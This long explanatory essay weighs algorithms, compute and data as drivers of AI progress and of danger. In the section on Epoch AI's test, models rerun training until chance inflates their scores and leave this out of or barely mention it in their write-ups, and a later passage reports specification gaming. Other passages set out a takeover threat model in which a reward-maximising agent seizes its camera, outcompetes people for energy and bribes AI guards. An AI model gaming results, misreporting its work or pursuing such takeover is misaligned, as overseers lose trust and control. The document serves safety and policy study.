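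Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from historical records, not experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates from different sources, all with efficiency gains of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. An older estimate for image recognition is lower, at 1.7 times a year, based on a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet between 2012 and 2019.

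The estimates of 3 or 4 times a year are uncertain, even though they agree. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Across the estimates for pretraining (the initial stage of training on a large body of data), the error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Researchers have little data because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho's study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess, which includes later stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure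 lies between 2 and 50.

### Whether a few ideas did most of the work

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small changes that add up. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by replacing the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

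The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern network would be 21.7 times more efficient than an older LSTM network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, far short of 22,000-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they did not test.

They found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes. As compute increased, the transformers improved faster than the LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

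A small difference in the rate of improvement can grow into a very large gain. Suppose two methods perform equally well at $10^{15}$ operations, and that their errors then shrink in proportion to $C^{-0.08}$ and $C^{-0.10}$. The second method's gain is

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{1 - 0.08/0.10} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.2}$$

which is 10 when the older method uses $10^{20}$ operations and 100 when it uses $10^{25}$. Nobody has to invent anything between those two points.

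Extending their measured trends to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the following gains over an LSTM.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Remaining improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The second row covers advice on how to spend a larger compute budget. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into bigger networks. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and found that network size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. The error in the earlier advice did little harm in small training runs and more in large ones. By this estimate, two changes produced 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

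At $10^{16}$ operations, a tiny budget by today's standards, algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have amounted to a factor of only about 20. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware improved by a factor of 32 over ten years. At this scale, better chips may therefore have contributed more than better algorithms.

The result depends on a long extrapolation. As Ho points out, the largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations, but the conclusions concern budgets up to a million times greater. The 2024 study, which used records of models trained at many scales, had found negligible changes in the rate of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two rates by 25 percent in either direction, the same two changes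 still accounted for most of the gain.

Their work also shows that any single yearly rate of efficiency gain depends on the method used for comparison. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. A series of ever larger models of this type appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models stay about twice as efficient, so their yearly gain is zero. Rapid progress measured against an old method may come entirely from using the same new method with more compute.

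How much this scale dependence matters depends on how often companies measure their gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a company that trains one model with $10^{25}$ operations and another a year later with $3 \times 10^{25}$. If the old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the second model, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new methods at the old scale, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because compute only tripled. Davidson concludes that better algorithms could still bring rapid progress with a fixed amount of compute, but he is guessing how companies measure their gains and asks them to publish the data.

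### How much of the gain is data

Ho doubted that algorithms in the narrow sense could have improved tenfold every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every improvement that compute does not explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that much of this remainder comes from better training data.

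Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained networks with combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. With $10^{19}$ operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

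The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens of text from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. The later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. This filtering changes what a model learns about the world, so in any comparison with AIXI it counts at least partly as a change to the world model.

Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on network design. Much of it kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, which let developers use more compute without necessarily reducing the compute that small runs needed. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for big networks, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

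Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he argues that the developers of GPT-2 trained it on the same text many times and may have chosen a poor balance between data and network size. Later improvements therefore reflect better use of data as well as better data. He estimates that quality alone gave a gain of a factor of 2 to 4.

The same essay divides the fall in the cost of training GPT-2 among several causes. Training the largest version cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, trained an equivalent model for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and about 3 to changes in the data and how Karpathy used it. That leaves slightly more than 2 for better use of the chips. The individual figures are rough, and he says some could be wrong by a factor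 of four.

Gundlach also studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible, using the same data throughout. The results are consistent with an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. The two gains that Patel and Han measured come to about 1.9 times a year if they multiply. Both figures are well below the 3 times a year that Genewein and colleagues use. The gap fits the idea that efficiency gains are larger at larger scales, but leading companies may also have better methods and data than the public ones in these tests.

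### Why the record cannot settle the question

Ideas, compute and data all grew together, so the historical record contains no case in which one of them increased greatly while the others stood still. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever remains after they account for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this model as $C = A \cdot T$, where $C$ is capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. One then calculates $A$ as $C/T$. But an extreme alternative is

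$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

in which better algorithms help only up to the limit that compute sets. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. If $T$ then rises to 100, capability goes from 100 to 10,000, and the old model would credit algorithms with a tenfold improvement that was waiting for compute all along.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different methods. No one has found a way to build a general agent that learns with little compute, but this is only moderate evidence that no such method exists, since the field had little reason to search for one while bigger training runs kept working.

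Small-scale experiments partly make up for this, because anyone can run a modern method with only the compute that earlier researchers had. Gundlach and colleagues did this and found small gains. But they could test only methods that people had invented and kept, many of them because they worked at large scale.

### Whether a model can invent a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more direct test of what it takes to find a better algorithm. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to match an advance that human researchers had made and the models had never seen. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for improving a language model after pretraining.

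Reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems usually tells the model only whether an attempt succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that many tasks also provide text explaining a failure, such as an error message. The paper's method, SDPO, has the model reassess its attempt using this text, then trains it to make the improved predictions without the text. The model learns which parts of its answer to change without needing a stronger teacher.

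Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each, but no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain, or 35 percent before Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning showed they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

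Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so the test came closer to measuring whether they could use a known algorithm. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye infer that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. A paper evidently leaves out some of the practical judgement needed to make its method work, even for a reader with ample compute.

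The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Models are also stronger when the goal is a fixed number. In July 2026, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reported that Fable 5 beat the best known solution in a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one graphics processor. Speeding up a known method gives quick, exact feedback, whereas an original method may show no benefit until most of its parts work.

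### Learning rules found by machine

Compute can also produce algorithms without a language model reasoning about them. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine find its own reinforcement learning rule, which determines how an agent should change its network after each experience. Human researchers had written nearly all the earlier successful rules, including the Q-learning rule that MuZero's developers used for comparison.

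In the discovery system, many agents learn to play games while a separate network sets targets for their predictions and actions. The system then measures whether following those targets earned the agents more reward, and adjusts the network accordingly. Over many rounds, the network becomes a learning rule that other agents can use in games it was not trained on. This rule outperformed all existing ones on the standard set of Atari games.

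The earlier system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learned its rule only from toy problems. That rule worked to some extent on Atari games but did not match the best human-designed methods. The 2025 system learned from a population of agents in complex environments, which takes far more computation. The two systems also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

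The rule in these experiments has features of both an algorithm and a trained system. It is a general method, but it is stored in a network's parameters, and its quality comes from the experience of many agents. Anyone with a copy can apply it without repeating the search. They still have to train each new agent with it, and the rule contains no knowledge of chemistry, traffic or any other subject.

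### Distillation and the transfer of learned content

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs neither the teacher's parameters nor its training code. Examples include the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and its training took about 3 percent as much compute as the teacher's.

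The roughly 30-fold saving came mostly from reusing what the teacher had already learned. Student and teacher were both transformers, so a better network design doesn't explain it. This is the clearest evidence from working systems that learned content can substitute for compute. It also complicates estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If a new model learned partly from an older model's answers, counting only the new model's training compute makes its algorithms look more efficient than they are.

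In 2026 the United States and China argued over distillation. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters (November 2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

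The compute figures make the American view plausible but don't prove it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A developer with much less compute has a strong reason to learn from someone else's model. But Chinese companies also have skilled researchers and their own data. No public experiment has retrained one of their models without the disputed outputs, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of their models' ability came from American models.

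Distillation gives a student model's developer examples of what the teacher can do, but not the private data and methods that produced those abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some improvements may work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and software, and so may not spread to its rivals. A company that relies on distillation would then have to find its own way to improve on the teacher, or wait for a better teacher.

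## Arguments about which ingredient carries the danger

Algorithms, compute and data grew together, so researchers cannot separate their effects by looking at the history of AI development. People who disagree about which matters most are therefore arguing largely about systems that nobody has built. Their disagreement matters only if a capable general planner would be dangerous, and the most careful argument that it would be comes from research on agents like AIXI.

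### Why a reward maximiser might seize control

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take over the process that delivers its reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a thought experiment about a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Because the number is always right, the usual worry that the designers chose the wrong goal does not apply.

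The agent still has to learn where its reward comes from, and two models fit everything it has seen. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. No such experiment can refute the proximal model, because the agent only ever receives what the camera records.

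Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simpler words, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on the result.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model.
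4. It can find a cheap experiment that separates the two models.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent runs the experiment and concludes that its reward depends on the camera. Its best plan is then to make sure the camera sees a 1 forever. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that such an agent would act even if doing so only raised its chance of permanent maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people with an off switch all threaten the camera, and spending more energy can always reduce those risks a little further. People need some of that energy to grow food,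 but if assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, the agent would win the contest for it.

Assumptions 2 to 4 amount to comparing what the agent could lose and gain by running the experiment. Suppose it loses at most one cycle's reward, which is 1. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera would earn 1 in every later cycle, and improving the world would earn 0.8. The expected gain from the experiment is then 0.2 times the number of cycles left, times the probability of the proximal model.

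| Agent | Probability of proximal model | Cycles left | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, with a long horizon | 1% | 10,000 | 20 | yes |
| General, with a short horizon | 1% | 5 | 0.01 | no |
| Trained only on chess | one in a billion | 10,000 | 0.000002 | no |

The numbers are invented, but the last row follows an example from Cohen's essay. An agent that has only seen chess boards can explain its rewards by assuming that the world is a chess board and that winning earns reward. The rival explanation takes far longer to describe because it must include a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects this protection to become rarer, because developers will probably build many advanced agents on pretrained world models that already describe computers and cameras.

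The argument therefore depends on a long horizon and a broad world model as well as on a planning algorithm. It also doesn't show how much compute such an agent would need. Cohen applies it only to AI that could take over the world if it tried, so assumption 6 is almost true by definition. He puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of such AI at no more than 61 percent, but that figure is a sum of his personal estimates about laws, enforcement and developers' choices.

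### Objections to the argument

Critics' main objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Reward determines which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens, but the agent need not represent reward as a goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn from the score what counts as success in each game, and then pursue that. He also thinks natural selection is a poor comparison, because it is much slower than a good learning algorithm at discarding unsuccessful behaviour. Critics answer that an agent can understand how to get reward and still not want it. One of their examples is a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than meditation but refuses it because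 it would change his goals.

The objection does not affect AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, and the AIXI-like agent in the AIXIjs maze did take control of its reward. The question is open for trained neural networks. Some AI developers add that neat arguments about incentives have often been wrong, because nobody can work out from first principles how training will generalise across millions of situations.

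Cohen and his co-authors also discuss designs to which their conclusion might not apply, such as agents that have a short horizon, imitate people, or avoid actions whose results they are unsure about. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent for which assumption 2 fails. He is less hopeful about adding safeguards to an unchanged planner. Switching the agent off may be too late if it has already started a second program to protect its reward. Using other AI systems as guards may also fail, because a more advanced agent could offer them permanent maximum reward if they don't intervene. This objection applies only to guards that also maximise reward.

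### What AIXI cannot learn about itself

AIXI would have an unusual weakness in any such contest. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls it a dualist because it treats its decisions as coming from outside the world. The usual comparison is with a video game player, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't expect anything on the screen to damage their brain. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes the possibility that an event in the world will change how AIXI chooses.

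If AIXI could run on a physical machine, it could learn that a blow to its camera would end its view of the room, because the blow would affect its percepts. It could also learn that a machine very like itself stands in the room. But it would not expect damage to its processor to alter its later decisions, so it would lack that reason to protect the processor. Participants in forum discussions disagree about how much experience could make up for this. An agent that had survived many small accidents might learn to avoid them because low rewards followed, but it can't learn this way from an accident that destroys it.

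An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* calls this version joint AIXI and finds that it can fail to learn even a trivial environment that repeats the agent's last action back as its percept. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so it does not show that joint AIXI would fail when it chooses its own. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 removes the problem for environments without randomness. Reflective AIXI, which can model worlds that contain agents like itself, handles the difficulty better. But it still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

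AIXI can take account of its own death without modelling itself. Some programs in its mixture stop producing percepts, and one can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example in which each cycle's reward counts half as much as the previous one. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 percent chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so an agent that knew this environment would choose the safe action. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real danger of death.

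The same paper states that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense to get reward, whatever form of reward they chose. AIXI's blind spot about its own hardware makes it worse at surviving, but an agent that will eventually wreck its hardware could do a lot of damage first. The blind spot also gives little reassurance about other planners, because a system built on a language model has learned from text about computers, power supplies and AI, so it can represent facts about its own hardware that AIXI's hypotheses leave out.

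### The case for a compact core algorithm

If such a planner would be dangerous, the next question is what keeps people from building one. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a small team might find a few deep insights and build a system that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world. In the scenarios he described, this could take days or weeks and need very little computing power.

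He could still be right despite AIXI's poor practical record. Participants in forum discussions have pointed out that AIXI has been of no use in building powerful AI, that its tractable approximations are too weak to be dangerous, and that the best AI systems are not cut-down versions of it. The experiments with MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors support all of this, but in them people tested only the approximations invented so far. An undiscovered method could find good plans with far less computation, and the weakness of context trees is no evidence about how well it would work. Arbital compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics lesson, which helps people reason about real objects without being a design for one.

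The best evidence that a much more efficient method exists is the human brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, revived Yudkowsky's position in a pair of essays that begins with *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He holds that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for it have to fit in the genome, whose three billion letters hold at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Few genetic changes separate people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets with a single brain design.

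Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, not language models, to reach this level. He thinks that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human ability and run it at human speed. He answers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable method by pointing to simple ideas that people missed for a long time, including wheels on suitcases and the design of Bitcoin.

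Legg's theorem does not rule this out, because a short learning program can acquire great complexity from data. A more serious objection comes from human history. People with essentially modern brains have existed for around 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. For most of that time the brain's algorithm and size hardly changed, while people passed on a changing stock of tools, techniques and language. The brain may therefore be evidence that a compact learner can use accumulated knowledge extremely well, but not that it could progress quickly without that knowledge. An artificial learner could read what people have already written, though, so it would not have to wait 300,000 years.

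Evidence from AI research is also mixed. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, but not much better. This could mean that no large improvement remains to be found and most gains come from scale. It could equally mean that the alternatives share a limitation, since developers train them all in much the same way.

### The case for accumulated content

Hanson replied in 2008 that minds are powerful mainly because of what they contain. He argued that progress comes from many modest innovations and a large store of knowledge, spread across a whole economy. A single team with a clever design would lack most of that content and have to trade for it or spend years collecting it. He spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades typing common-sense facts into a computer.

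Some evolutionary psychologists describe the mind similarly. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2023) writes that evolution filled the human mind with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Yudkowsky had written before the debate that intelligence expresses a complex set of principles. He and Hanson therefore disagreed less about the complexity of minds than about how quickly one project could assemble what it needed.

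Much of what has happened since favours Hanson. Programs built from AIXI improved when people gave them better models and more useful questions, distillation transfers a teacher model's abilities for a fraction of the original compute, and broadly capable AI came from a large industry. But Cyc, whose knowledge people entered by hand, did not lead to general AI. Today's broadly capable systems got their knowledge from training networks on text, with code that is tiny compared with the result. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a general method can gather knowledge without people entering it piece by piece.

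The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the two views of the brain behind this dispute. In one, the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, and learning mostly adjusts them. In the other, a universal learning algorithm builds most of the mechanisms from experience. Supporters of the second view trace it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a similar structure throughout.

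Some of them add that the necessary algorithms are simple and have been known for decades, and that developers only need to scale them up. They agree with Byrnes that the core algorithm is compact, but disagree that it has yet to be discovered. If they are right, there is no secret algorithm to protect, and an agent's danger depends on how much compute and experience its developers give it.

Content takes a long time to acquire, but it is also quick to copy, which weakens it as a barrier. Hanson explains why a newcomer would struggle to build a capable system from nothing, but a newcomer who obtains a finished model gets the accumulated content in one file.

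### The case for compute

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* supports an emphasis on compute instead. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs that searched deeply overtook programs full of chess expertise, and the same happened in speech recognition. If this continues, whoever has the most compute will tend to have the most capable systems, and clever designs will matter mainly for how well they use it.

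Sutton, though, recommended search and learning, not compute alone. More compute hardly improves AIXItl or full expectimax, and exhaustive search made Hamrick's agents worse. Sutton's lesson applies to methods that keep improving with scale, which researchers had to find.

The best policy argument for focusing on compute is that it can be monitored in ways that ideas can't. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use enough electricity to be noticeable. But efficiency gains steadily weaken any fixed limit on compute. If training efficiency triples each year, a system that needs $10^{26}$ operations to train today would need only $10^{24}$ in a little over four years. If it improves tenfold each year, the same drop would take two years.

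### What each position would restrict

Someone who thinks a core algorithm is decisive has reason to restrict research, while someone who thinks content is decisive would protect finished models, and someone who thinks compute is decisive would control chips. Proposals to control chips are the most developed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

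MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines limits on compute with limits on research. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with the following rules for training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above $10^{24}$ | prohibited |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | requires approval and monitoring |
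| Below $10^{22}$ | no approval or monitoring |

A thousand AI chips averaging $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second each would reach the upper limit in about 23 days. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Existing models could remain in use. To enforce the rules, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them.

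Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research because better algorithms and data would make models trained below the limit increasingly capable. The coalition would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but accept that new methods could undermine it and that the political will is missing. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI and some added risk of authoritarian control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of a possible agreement, not the only acceptable version.

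Byrnes's scenario is a hard test for this plan. A gaming card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about three years of continuous work to reach even $10^{22}$. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, which is also below the ban's threshold. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, limits on chips would not stop it, and only the restrictions on research, which are the hardest part to enforce, would remain. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is difficult for inspectors to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

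Protecting content means securing model weights, the stored parameters of a trained network. A network with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a single theft could undo years of restraint. Security can delay the spread of a private model, but it can't recall a published one, stop a rival from training its own, or prevent a customer from using a model's answers to train another.

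In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter suggest a possible ban on AI agents that combine long-range planning with heavy computation and operate around people. The ban would leave each of these ingredients legal on its own. This fits their argument, because an agent that lacks any one of them may never reach the step at which it seizes its reward. But inspectors would have to determine what a system is planning for, which is much harder than counting chips.

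### A chemistry system with parts removed

To make these differences concrete, imagine a system that plans how to make new molecules. It has a textbook on planning that includes the AIXI formula, models of chemistry and the wider world, trained planning habits that pick out promising steps, and plenty of compute. It could cause harm by pursuing a plan of its own or by helping someone make something toxic. We can remove each part in turn, keeping the other three, and ask what the system could still do.

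Removing the textbook changes very little. The system can no longer explain expectimax, but its code and habits still lead it to propose actions, predict their results and choose the best one. A chess player does not get worse by forgetting the definition of minimax. If the system can reason about its own work, it could also rediscover the rule, which is short.

Removing the model of the wider world has a much larger effect. It leaves a domain-restricted system, which its developers have deliberately limited to knowledge of one field. The system can't plan to deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer, because it has no representation of operators or computers. Cohen's chess agent is in this position, and assumption 3 fails for it. Giving such a system the textbook would not restore the danger, since it could use the formula only to make plans about molecules.

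A person could still use the system to make a toxic compound, because their own knowledge of people, shops and buildings would supply the world model it lacks. The system might also exploit its reward within chemistry. For example, if it were rewarded for making a glowing drug, and a light detector measured the amount, it could learn to make an impurity that glows more brightly instead. This is a small version of the camera problem, and it would waste money without threatening anyone outside the laboratory.

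The restriction must also hold in practice. A large enough collection of chemistry data contains traces of the wider world, because laboratory notes mention colleagues, suppliers and broken instruments. A system that runs real experiments could learn more from the results. Cohen also doubts that developers will keep choosing narrow systems. People currently decide which narrow problems are worth solving, as they did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A sufficiently advanced general agent could choose such problems better than people can, which would reduce the incentive to build restricted systems.

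Removing a system's trained planning habits makes long plans impractical to search for. With 100 possible reactions at each step, a ten-step plan has $10^{20}$ possible combinations, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three million years to go through them. If trained habits narrow the choice to three reactions per step, only 59,049 combinations remain, which the same computer could check in a fraction of a second. Without the habits, the system could still search all 10,000 two-step combinations almost instantly, so it would remain useful to someone who needed only a short plan.

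It may also be impossible to remove the habits and keep the rest. If the model of the wider world comes from human text, it predicts what people do in many situations, including how they plan. A program could then recover useful habits by using that model to predict what a skilled chemist would try next.

Removing the compute stops everything, but only until someone restores it. The files still exist, and running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. By the usual rules of thumb, training a network with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, while writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$. The gaming card from the earlier example could do that in a fraction of a second. A limit on large training runs would therefore prevent someone from creating the system, but not from running an existing copy.

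| Part removed | Harm from the system's own plans | Help for a person who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planning textbook | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Model of the wider world | mostly gone | largely unchanged |
| Trained planning habits | limited to short plans | limited to short plans |
| Compute for training | unchanged once the system exists | unchanged once the system exists |
| All compute | none while it is missing | none while it is missing |

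These answers are judgements, and they depend on which harm one has in mind. Restricting a system to one field is a good defence against the takeover that Cohen and his co-authors describe, but a poor one against people misusing the system within that field.

### Why the danger has no fixed shares

If the ingredients multiply each other, there is no way to say what percentage of the danger comes from each. Suppose a system's capability is $A \times B$, where $A$ is the quality of its algorithm and $B$ is its compute, and both rise from 1 to 10. Capability rises from 1 to 100. If the algorithm improves first, it adds 9 and the compute then adds 90. If the compute increases first, the figures are reversed. The algorithm therefore accounts for either 9 percent or 91 percent of the gain, depending only on the order.

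Comparing logarithms, as estimates of effective compute do, avoids this by giving each factor half. But that works only if the factors simply multiply, and the real ingredients do not. In Hex, extra training could replace search, so heuristics partly substitute for compute. In the chemistry system, no amount of compute could replace the missing model of the wider world, because searching longer through reactions never reveals facts about people.

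One can estimate how much an ingredient would add for a particular person, given what that person already has. The AIXI formula adds almost nothing for anyone. It has been public since 2000, so another copy provides no new information, and even its first readers could do little with it because it is only a specification. A trained model would add a great deal for someone with a modest computer and no training data, but very little for a company that already has a better model.

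A new efficient method could add much more than the formula did, because it would let many people do more with the compute they already have. At 2025 prices, $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations cost roughly $200,000, so a training run of $10^{26}$ operations cost about $67 million. A method that reached the same result with a thousandth of the compute would cost about $67,000, which a small business could afford. The largest companies would also gain, since they could run the new method on all their compute.

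The danger such a method would spread depends on what else it needed. If it required trillions of words of well-chosen text, or practical skill that a paper doesn't convey, most readers could not use it straight away. If it learned as efficiently as a child, as Byrnes expects, those barriers would be low. Nobody can take back a published idea, so a researcher who found such a method would have to judge its effects before releasing it.
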